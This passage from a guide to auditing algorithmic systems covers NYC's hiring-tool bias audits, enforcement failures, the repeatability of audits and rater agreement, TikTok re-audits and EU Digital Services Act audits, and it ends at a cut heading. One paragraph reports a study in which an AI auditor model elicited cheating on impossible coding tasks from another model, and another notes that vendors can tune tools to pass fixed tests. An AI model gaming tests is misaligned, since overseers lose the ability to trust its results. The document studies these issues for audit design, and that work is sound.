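At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios were in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none were in comparisons by sex alone. *Null Compliance* reported an earlier count that looks far more favourable, with 96% of 386 ratios above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and each ratio was independent of the others, an audit with 23 ratios would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Many of the low ratios could be due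 to small groups.

The reports left out basic facts that a reader needs:

| Missing from the report | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| The date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| The job or type of position | 62% |
| The auditor's name | 3.4% |

The reports were hard to compare from one year to the next. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Without a version number for the tool, outsiders could not tell whether a change in the ratios came from a new version or from different applicants. Some employers and auditors also posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

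Some tables also contained plain errors, with selection rates that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's definition, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. It usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis of comparison. That choice affects every other group's ratio. If a small group has a selection rate of 50% but the auditor compares everyone with a larger group at 40%, a group at 30% gets a ratio of 0.75 when it should get 0.60.

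DCWP's own example calculation contains a mistake. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, or 50%. The figures in its table by race and sex add up to 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 172, or about 44%. The second set of figures gives an impact ratio of 0.84, not the 0.97 that the department printed.

Some firms drew strong conclusions from weak evidence. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when race or sex data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. A dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, although the audit used only test data. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

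The researchers probably missed some audits, and they could examine only what employers had chosen to publish. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns for stronger audits, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the counts. They recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format and a ban on overwriting old reports, among other measures. These three would cost little and would have saved the researchers much of their search.

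### Why silence is not proof of a breach

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%).

An employer for which the students found no audit may still have been following the law, so the figures can't show that 95% of employers were breaking it. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because a recruiter gives more weight to something else. It may also have sent its notices by email or posted the audit where the students didn't look. An employer is probably breaking the law if it uses a covered tool and is still searching for an auditor, doesn't know about the law, or is hiding a bad result, but outsiders can't tell these cases from the lawful ones.

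The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They can't count the employers that fail to comply, because outsiders don't know how many the law covers. The 18 published audits would mean 45% compliance if the law covered 40 of the 391 employers, but only 6% if it covered 300.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's fines. No federal body had offered protection to employers that published audits under a local law. If employers with poor results are less likely to publish, the ratios on public websites will be better than those of hiring tools in general. The researchers suggest this may be why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8.

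Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, auditors had serious trouble obtaining the data they needed and worried that the law's vague terms would let bad actors choose favourable data or comply in form only. Data is hard to obtain partly because the law binds employers, while the vendor usually holds the model and its training data, and the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

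The same researchers analysed public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and the exclusion of groups such as disabled applicants from the required audits. The narrow definition makes it hard to tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. A simpler rule could require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses software to screen applicants and, if so, why the audit requirement does or doesn't apply. Inspectors could then check whether those statements were true.

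### The state's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the state's team tested whether complaints would get through by calling 311, the city's public hotline, to report problems with hiring tools. In 75% of the test calls, the complaint never reached DCWP because operators misdirected it. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

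The state's team also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the team found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

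The 17 are potential violations, and several may belong to one company, so they don't show that half of the companies broke the law. Still, the gap between 1 and 17 is too large to be explained by disagreement over borderline cases. The review also covered only companies that had published something, so it could not show how many others should have.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because applicants rarely know whether the law covers a tool, and most test complaints were misrouted. DCWP would therefore receive few complaints even if non-compliance were widespread.

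DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and probably did some of the audits under review, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings matches theirs.

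### What the city has done since

The department has changed more since then than its reply suggested. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026. The mayor has given DCWP more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In an autumn 2026 speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

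New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

It is less clear how much this has affected enforcement of Local Law 144. The state's audit described enforcement actions as rare, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they published in 2025. The department must also divide its new staff among hiring tools, junk fees, personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

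Sources disagree about what DCWP can do without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement, and WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could write to the 373 employers on whose websites the students found no audit and ask which tools they use and how much weight they give the output. The answers would show how many of these employers the law covers, which can't be determined by searching their websites.

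## Making an audit repeatable

When the state repeated New York City's review of 32 companies, it found far more potential violations than the city had. Anyone who relies on an audit needs some assurance that repeating it would not change the result this much.

A result can be both repeatable and reproducible and still go out of date when the vendor changes the tool.

| Question | How to check it for the hiring tool | What commonly goes wrong |
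|---|---|---|
| Repeatability: does the same team get the same result again? | Run the same applications through version 4.2 a second time | Random outputs, or a model update between the two runs |
| Reproducibility: does another team get it from the written method? | Give a second firm the method and the records, but not the result | Unrecorded judgement calls, data the first team can't share, or results that depend on who is looking |
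| Does the result still hold after the system changes? | Repeat the test on the new version | New models, new settings or different applicants |

A language model's output is partly random, so a tool that uses one may score the same CV differently on two occasions. Silent updates are harder to notice, because a vendor may rent its model from another company, which can replace the model without changing its name. Personalisation also makes social media audits harder to repeat, because the same app shows different videos to different accounts.

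An audit's result can depend on unrecorded judgement calls. Suppose 100 of 500 men and 33 of 200 women reached the first page, and 12 of the women applied twice without reaching it either time. If the auditor counts people, the women's impact ratio is 0.165 / 0.20 = 0.83. If the auditor counts applications, it is (33/212) / 0.20 = 0.78. A second team that doesn't know which count the first team used could reach the opposite conclusion under the four-fifths rule from the same logs.

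A team repeating an audit may have no right to receive the confidential records the first team used. It can sometimes work with them in the same secure room as the first team. Otherwise, it can run the first team's code on invented records, which tests the calculation but not the result.

A repeatable audit can still be inaccurate. A script that drops the same 40 applicants on every run will keep producing the same wrong ratio.

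### How much results vary between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents on 500 software-repair tasks, using twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). They ran each combination ten times under identical settings, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

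One agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs even with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model give the same answer every time. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can change a word, and an early change may lead the agent to try a different solution. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds causes outside the model, such as tool errors, time limits and ambiguous tasks.

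Other tests give steadier results. *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' paper on a family of Arabic language models, reports that almost 90% of results varied by less than one point when each model was run three times on every benchmark. The largest variation was on a test with only 100 questions, where the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points. An auditor should therefore measure the variation for the system and test being used instead of borrowing a figure from elsewhere.

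That measurement also helps auditors choose the number of runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two single runs of an unchanged system can differ by about 4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.5), so a vendor's claim of a three-point improvement is weak evidence if it rests on one run of each version. With five runs on each side, the averages for an unchanged system should usually differ by less than 1.9 points.

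An average can hide tasks on which a system is unreliable. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government institutes tested two models several times on each of 79 cybersecurity tasks. One model had mixed results on 45 of the tasks and the other on 39. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts per task is a reasonable starting point for similar tests.

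The statistic an auditor reports should depend on the criterion. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. For a criterion such as "the agent must never disclose one applicant's data to another", an average would be misleading, because a single failure breaks the rule.

### How much two teams can disagree

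Two teams can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose they independently assess 40 of the vendor's controls.

| | Team B passes | Team B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A passes | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Team A fails | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 controls, or 75%. But both teams pass most controls, so they would often agree even if they handed out their passes at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of audio models, gives the formula for two raters:

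κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Team A passes 80% of controls and team B passes 75%. By chance, both would pass 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% and both would fail 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, so the expected agreement is 65%. The observed agreement is 75%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.29. Across 40 controls, chance alone would produce 26 agreements, and the teams reached 4 of the 14 possible agreements beyond that.

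The low figure reflects a real weakness. Between them, the two teams marked 14 controls as failed, but they agreed on only 4 of those. A vendor that has to fix a failed control could reasonably ask whether another auditor would also have failed it.

Kappa can mislead too, especially when nearly all the answers are the same. On one question in *AStockArena* (2026), two sets of annotations of financial agents' work agreed in 94.4% of 1,293 cases, but kappa was only 0.48. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.94. For the 40 controls above, AC1 would be about 0.62, more than twice the kappa.

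The auditor should therefore choose the statistic before comparing the ratings, as the two raters in *Beyond Training* (2026) did. Their kappa was 0.74 under the weighting they had chosen in advance, but would have been 0.63 or 0.53 under two other common versions. They rated only seven items, and changing one rating would have moved the kappa by about 0.13. Even with 40 controls, a rough 95% interval for the kappa of 0.29 runs from −0.10 to 0.67. Publishing the full table of passes and failures lets readers judge the agreement for themselves.

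Experts can disagree widely when they assess the same item. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 add-ons for AI agents that do medical research and gave the same rank to only 28 of them (37%). The weighted kappa was 0.27, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 at most. The experts had not first calibrated their scoring on shared examples. Two audit teams could calibrate theirs on five controls and then leave those controls out of the comparison.

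Replacing human annotators with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the annotators.

An AI auditor's instructions can matter even more. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used one model to invent situations that might lead another to misbehave, while a panel of three models scored the result from 1 to 10. In one pairing, the average score for cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor model could read records of the other model's behaviour on a related benchmark. A short summary of the benchmark had most of this effect. In two pairings, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the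 score from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The audited models hadn't changed, so to repeat the audit, a second team would need every instruction and file that the auditor model received.

### What happened when researchers repeated audits of TikTok

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat audits of the For You page, where TikTok recommends videos. They worked mainly from a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman and a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues. They ran their audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the older study.

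The researchers ran automated accounts in pairs. In most tests, both accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. One account was a control, while the other was in a different country, watched some videos for longer, liked videos or followed their creators. If the two feeds diverged by more than chance would explain, the difference in behaviour or location had probably influenced the recommendations.

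The researchers repeated some of their own tests with new accounts and found no significant differences, so their method was repeatable over a short period. Reproducing the two earlier studies was much harder and took about nine person-months. One study's published code lacked essential parts, including the description of its database, and the link to the other study's code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video, and the written method sometimes contradicted the code. One of the original tests was about a sports event that was long over.

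TikTok had changed as well. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream. The website's structure changed several times during the study, so the team had to rewrite code. TikTok banned five accounts before the audit ended and 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit there.

| | Earlier audits | 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|
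| Action with the strongest effect on recommendations | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
| Average similarity between the feeds of accounts that behaved identically | 35% | 10% |
| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little further effect | Strong effect when an account watched videos four times over |
| Share of videos matching the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

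Only the last result clearly held up, but the repeat can't show that TikTok changed its algorithm. The earlier researchers had not published the videos their accounts received, so nobody could tell whether the algorithm or the available videos had changed. At least one earlier design was also flawed, because its accounts spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching the others.

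The new findings have weaknesses too. The researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, as European privacy law allows, and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok's recommender may therefore not have used those actions, which would make watching look more important than it is. Most tests also used only one pair of accounts.

The results also depended on the measure. The researchers found no consistent extra effect from watching when they compared feeds by the popularity of the videos. When they compared hashtags, watching had the strongest effect, although the differences were only about one or two percentage points.

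Mosnar and colleagues published their code, data and analysis. Code alone would not have been enough, because a platform can break it at any time. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) warns of this risk to its own code. Saved recommendations remain useful after the code stops working, since another team can apply a new measure to them.

### A procedure for a repeatable audit

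The following steps would prevent or reveal most of these problems. Several draw on *Best Practice* (2026), the same international network's guidance for outside evaluators of language models.

1. **Fix the criteria and the analysis before seeing any results.** Write down the groups, period, exclusions, statistic and threshold, and deposit a dated copy with someone outside the team. For the hiring tool, this includes whether to count people or applications.
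2. **Record the system version and settings.** Include the date, the temperature and all standing instructions. If the vendor rents its model, name the company that runs it, because two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities.
3. **Keep the inputs, code and seeds.** A seed is the number from which a computer generates a random sequence, so a second team can use it to draw the same sample of applicants. It won't make a model on someone else's server give identical answers.
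4. **Run repeated trials.** Begin with a small trial to find faults in the test itself. Then run the same 50 applications on the first and last days of the audit. If the scores move by more than they do between runs on a single day, the vendor may have changed the model.
5. **Report intervals and what they cover.** Repeated runs on the same applications measure the tool's randomness. They don't measure how the ratio would change with different applicants, which needs the kind of interval calculated for New York's audits.
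6. **Log every judgement.** Record who made it, when and why, whether that person had already seen the results, and what the result would have been under the main alternative.
7. **Have a second team redo a sample.** Choose perhaps 10 of the 40 controls at random and add any close calls. The second team should work only from the written method, without knowing the first team's conclusions. Each question it has to ask points to a gap in the method.
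8. **Set the events that will trigger a new audit.** Agree them with the vendor before either side knows the result.

Clients will most want to drop the second team's sample because it costs the most. If the budget is short, repeating three controls is better than repeating none. Calculations from saved records are cheap to repeat in full.

### What belongs in the working papers

The working papers connect the evidence to the opinion. For the hiring tool, they should contain the dated plan and every change to it, the contract, the requests for data and any refusals, the original extracts, the code, the complete outputs of every run, interview notes, the log of judgements and the second team's results. If a model graded the outputs, they should also include its instructions and answers. Each run needs a label marking it as a trial or a final test, so that nobody can later present a lucky trial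 as the result.

A reviewer who has only the audit file should be able to trace the figure of 0.83 in the report back to 700 applicants and find out why the auditor didn't count the 12 repeat applications.

The auditor's reviewer, the second team and any regulator or accreditation body that oversees the audit should be able to inspect everything, under a duty of confidentiality. The vendor should see the evidence behind a finding so that it can correct factual errors, but not test items that the auditor plans to reuse or the names of staff who spoke in confidence. The employer that commissioned the audit needs the method, the results and how far the second team agreed. The public can have the plan, the code and totals for groups large enough that nobody can identify an applicant.

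Outsiders can't check an audit if only the client can inspect the audit file. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied four audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act but had no access to the confidential annexes with the detailed technical procedures. They could compare the auditors' accounts of their work but could not verify them.

### When to audit again

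An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for acting on a bad result, but a ranking model can change on any day. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding include the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The quarterly retests under AIUC-1 are a simpler version of this, but a tool that its vendor updates every week will change many times between retests.

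For the hiring tool, the contract could contain these triggers.

| Event | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains or replaces the model | All tests of outputs |
| The company that supplies the model updates it | The fixed set of 50 applications, then all output tests if scores move beyond the normal variation |
| The employer changes the cut-off or uses the tool for a new type of job | The impact ratios for the jobs affected |
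| A group's share of applicants changes by more than an agreed amount | The impact ratios for all groups |
| Someone reports a serious failure | The related tests and controls |
| A year passes without a full audit | Everything |

The auditor should compare each new version of the tool with the version it audited. If it compared each version only with the previous one, the vendor could make ten small changes, none large enough to trigger a new audit, and end up with a very different tool.

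Triggers also work only if the auditor learns about changes. KPMG, which audited TikTok, reported that it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender systems, so it could not determine whether users' choices had altered their recommendations properly throughout the period. A contract can require the vendor to announce changes, and the auditor can run the fixed applications every week to catch unannounced ones.

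Updating software without adequate review can have serious consequences. Davis and colleagues cite analyses of the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software and put it into use without adequate review.

### Fixed tests and freedom to investigate

If every auditor runs the same tests, buyers can compare vendors and track one vendor over time. The audits that Solarova and colleagues studied lacked common tests. For example, platforms had to let users change how the service recommends content. The firm that audited YouTube reported comparing recommendations before and after changing the options. For Facebook and Instagram, the same firm reported checking that users could find and change the options, which does not show whether the options affect recommendations.

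If an auditor always swaps the same 20 male and female first names to test a tool for gender bias, the vendor can make the tool ignore those names and leave the rest unchanged. A fixed test also can't detect a problem that its designers never considered. And it may be too early to settle on one method, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

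An auditor who is free to investigate could notice that applicants with an employment gap of exactly nine months rank unusually low and ask whether the tool is penalising maternity leave. But testing many groups can produce false positives. If the tool treats everybody equally and the auditor tests 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to show a disparity by chance.

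Mixed designs keep some of both advantages. In one such design, the auditor searches for problems in part of the data and tests for them in the rest. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) divided its analysis this way. It also fixed the three topics and three outcomes it would examine before running any statistical tests. It reported all nine combinations, adjusted for the number of comparisons and logged every departure from the plan. An auditor of the hiring tool could look for unexpected gaps in the spring applications and test the most worrying ones on the autumn applications. This takes longer than splitting one season's records in half, but it avoids making small groups smaller.

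In another design, the auditor runs the same public tests every year for comparison and adds private tests that the vendor has never seen. Reusing some of the private tests each year lets the auditor tell whether the new ones are harder. If a vendor's results improve on the public tests but not on the private ones, the vendor has probably prepared for the public tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has launched a similar programme that tests models on data they could not have seen in advance, starting with models that process images and text.

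The contract can also reserve time for open investigation, such as 10 of the 70 days in the team plan above. Brundage and colleagues favour a standard process in which auditors can still choose methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. In the report, the auditor should label anything found in those ten days as exploratory until it has been confirmed on new data. The following year, a test for any confirmed problem can be added to the public core, and the auditor can use new private items to check whether the vendor has fixed the problem or only learned to pass the test.

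## Reporting an opinion: the yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU

Most people who rely on an audit never see the working papers. An employer choosing a hiring tool may have to work out from the auditor's report alone what the auditor checked, how thoroughly, and what remains unknown. Since late 2024, the largest online platforms in the EU have published audit reports every year under the Digital Services Act, so readers can compare dozens of them.

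### What the report must contain

| Part of the report | What it should state for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | Version 4.2, warehouse jobs, January to June 2026; the auditor did not examine office jobs, race, age or disability |
| Criteria | A women's impact ratio of at least 0.8, counting people and not applications, which the employer set before the audit |
| Methods | How the auditor drew the records, chose samples and ran tests, and any change to the plan |
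| Evidence seen and refused | Ranking logs for 700 applicants; the vendor refused to show its training data |
| Findings by severity | Serious: the vendor changed the ranking settings in April without a bias test. Minor: one bias review has no signature |
| Opinion | Whether the tool met each criterion, and the level of assurance |
| Limits | The version and period covered, known gaps in the data, and who may rely on the report |

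The auditor should define the severity levels in advance and rank findings by the harm they could cause. The auditor should also report any refusals to provide information, because readers will otherwise assume that a missing criterion was met. If the employer asked whether the training data favoured men and the vendor withheld the data, the auditor should keep that criterion in the report and mark it "unable to conclude".

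### The same result at two levels of assurance

Suppose two auditors both calculate a women's impact ratio of 0.83, but one gives limited assurance and the other reasonable assurance.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Recalculates the ratio from the vendor's spreadsheet and asks staff how they made it | Draws records from the live system, reconciles them with the employer's list and traces 50 applicants in each direction |
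| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the ratio was below 0.8." | "In our opinion, the ratio was at least 0.8, in all material respects." |

The limited-assurance conclusion means only that the auditor saw no sign of failure. If the spreadsheet left out 40 rejected women, the auditor might never notice. In the reasonable-assurance conclusion, the auditor states with high but not absolute confidence that the tool met the criterion.

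Audits under the Digital Services Act must give reasonable assurance, a demanding standard for duties without a numerical measure, such as assessing risks diligently. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that applying this standard to qualitative company systems has few precedents.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 37 of the Act requires each very large platform or search engine to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These are services that about 10% of the EU's population use each month, as Peers explains. The auditor assesses whether the company complies with duties that range from handling complaints to reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. The audit also covers any voluntary codes of conduct that the company has signed under the Act.

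The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. A service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation, and the auditor must finish within a year after that. ChatGPT, which the Commission designated in August 2026, should therefore have a first report by about the end of 2027. The report must name the audit team, justify the sample sizes and include the contract between the auditor and the platform.

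For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks it used or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

An auditor who can't reach any of these conclusions with reasonable assurance must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, which makes it a poor measure of how much is wrong. A platform with 60 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each would receive a negative overall opinion about 98% of the time.

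The auditor must also state a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or departures from the rules would affect the conclusion. For example, platforms must confirm receipt of reports of illegal content. If an auditor samples 200 reports and finds three without a confirmation (1.5%), the conclusion could be positive with a 5% threshold but negative with a 1% threshold. Some duties allow no tolerance for errors or departures. In its audit of the social network X, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO applied no materiality threshold to the duty to designate a single contact point for authorities.

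If the opinion isn't positive, the platform must take due account of the auditor's recommendations, adopt an "audit implementation report" within one month, and publish it. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. The next year's auditor checks whether the platform met its duties relating to the previous audit.

### Who audited whom

Three accounting firms carried out 17 of the 19 audits published in 2024, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

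| Auditor | Services audited in the 2024 reports |
|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon's store, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | X |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

Only two of these services changed auditors for the 2025 reports. AliExpress moved from KPMG to FTI, and X moved from FTI to BDO.

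### How the opinions were distributed

Zornetta tabulated the 2024 results for each service. Added together, they give 1,305 results.

| Result in the 2024 reports | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 1,063 | 81% |
| Partly compliant | 93 | 7% |
| Not compliant | 39 | 3% |
| No conclusion because of a Commission investigation | 53 | 4% |
| No conclusion for lack of evidence | 57 | 4% |

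"Partly compliant" counts as a negative conclusion. EY's audit of Google Play, published by Google (2025), labels it "negative – except for", meaning that the service complied apart from a specified failure. When partly compliant conclusions are included, 11% of the conclusions that auditors did reach were negative, the same figure as in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG's study is the fullest comparison of the two years, though some of the audit opinions it counts are the firm's own.

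| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive overall opinion, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative overall opinions in 2024, probably because it includes the two services that KPMG lists separately. In 2025, the adult site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion and Snapchat the only positive opinion with comments. Temu and the adult site XNXX had published no audit by December 2025.

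Some of the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% probably reflects progress. But the 2025 figures include four new services, and the percentages appear to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. A change of auditor can also change the result. FTI gave X nine negative conclusions in 2024, and BDO gave it none in 2025.

Negative conclusions became more common for some duties. Their share rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about their report and how to challenge the decision. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Part of Wikipedia's increase may come from how KPMG counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article.

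By 1 December 2026, companies had published some of the third-round reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports' main themes, but it is too early to count all the opinions.

### Why auditors declined to conclude

In the 2024 reports, auditors reached no conclusion in 110 of the 1,305 cases, or about 8%. In 57 of these, they lacked evidence. LinkedIn, for example, had no documented inventory of the systems it used to produce its transparency reports, and Deloitte could not design another way to check the figures. Deloitte's four clients account for 55 of the 57 cases. These clients may have kept unusually poor records, or Deloitte may have been more willing than other firms to admit that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

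The other 53 cases concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases. It says this is because the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

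Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY could not cite a lack of access either. Holznagel has the better argument, because reasonable assurance has never required an auditor to have all the information that others have, and under the delegated regulation, signs of trouble from outside sources are grounds for more testing. FTI showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion during an investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks, although the Commission was already investigating X's handling of those risks.

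X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and withheld its conclusion on ten duties under investigation.

BDO's report also shows how an overall opinion can mislead. The firm reached positive conclusions, with or without comments, on 51 duties. For another 14, it checked only the design of X's procedures, because X had reported no occasion to use them. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A sceptical auditor would ask why a social network of that size had reported no such cases in ten months.

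BDO found no breach but called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)" because ten conclusions were missing. Under the delegated regulation, a negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion. EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram in 2025 and gave no overall opinion. KPMG's count of 19 negative opinions includes BDO's, and a reader who saw only the label would wrongly think that BDO had found a breach.

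### Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings

The Commission has since reached its own findings on several of the same matters. Its December 2025 fine against X covered the obstruction of researchers and an advertising archive that lacked essential data. It also fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) cites the Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the Commission charged Temu with failing to reduce the risk of illegal products. It has since fined Temu too, and Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts the total fines for X, AliExpress and Temu at €870 million.

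| Service and subject | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| X, researchers' access to public data | FTI, 2024: compliant; BDO, 2025: none | Breach |
| X, advertising archive | BDO, 2025: none | Breach |
| TikTok, addictive design | KPMG, 2024: none on systemic risks or the protection of minors | Preliminary finding of breach |
| AliExpress, illegal products | KPMG, 2024: none on systemic risks | Breach |
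| Temu, illegal products | No audit published by December 2025 | Breach, after a preliminary finding |

In the one case where an auditor reached a conclusion, the Commission disagreed. According to Zornetta, FTI's view of researcher access contradicted the Commission's preliminary charges against X, and FTI had based that view on a review of X's internal processes. Checking a sample of researchers' rejected applications would have been a better test.

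These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate for more than a thousand conclusions, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach. The preliminary finding on TikTok could also change. But the cases show that the audits were least useful to the public on the matters that led to the largest penalties. FTI's criticism of X's risk assessment would be a fairer test of a critical auditor, but the Commission had not decided that part of the case when Albert wrote in December 2025.

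### Criteria that the platform wrote

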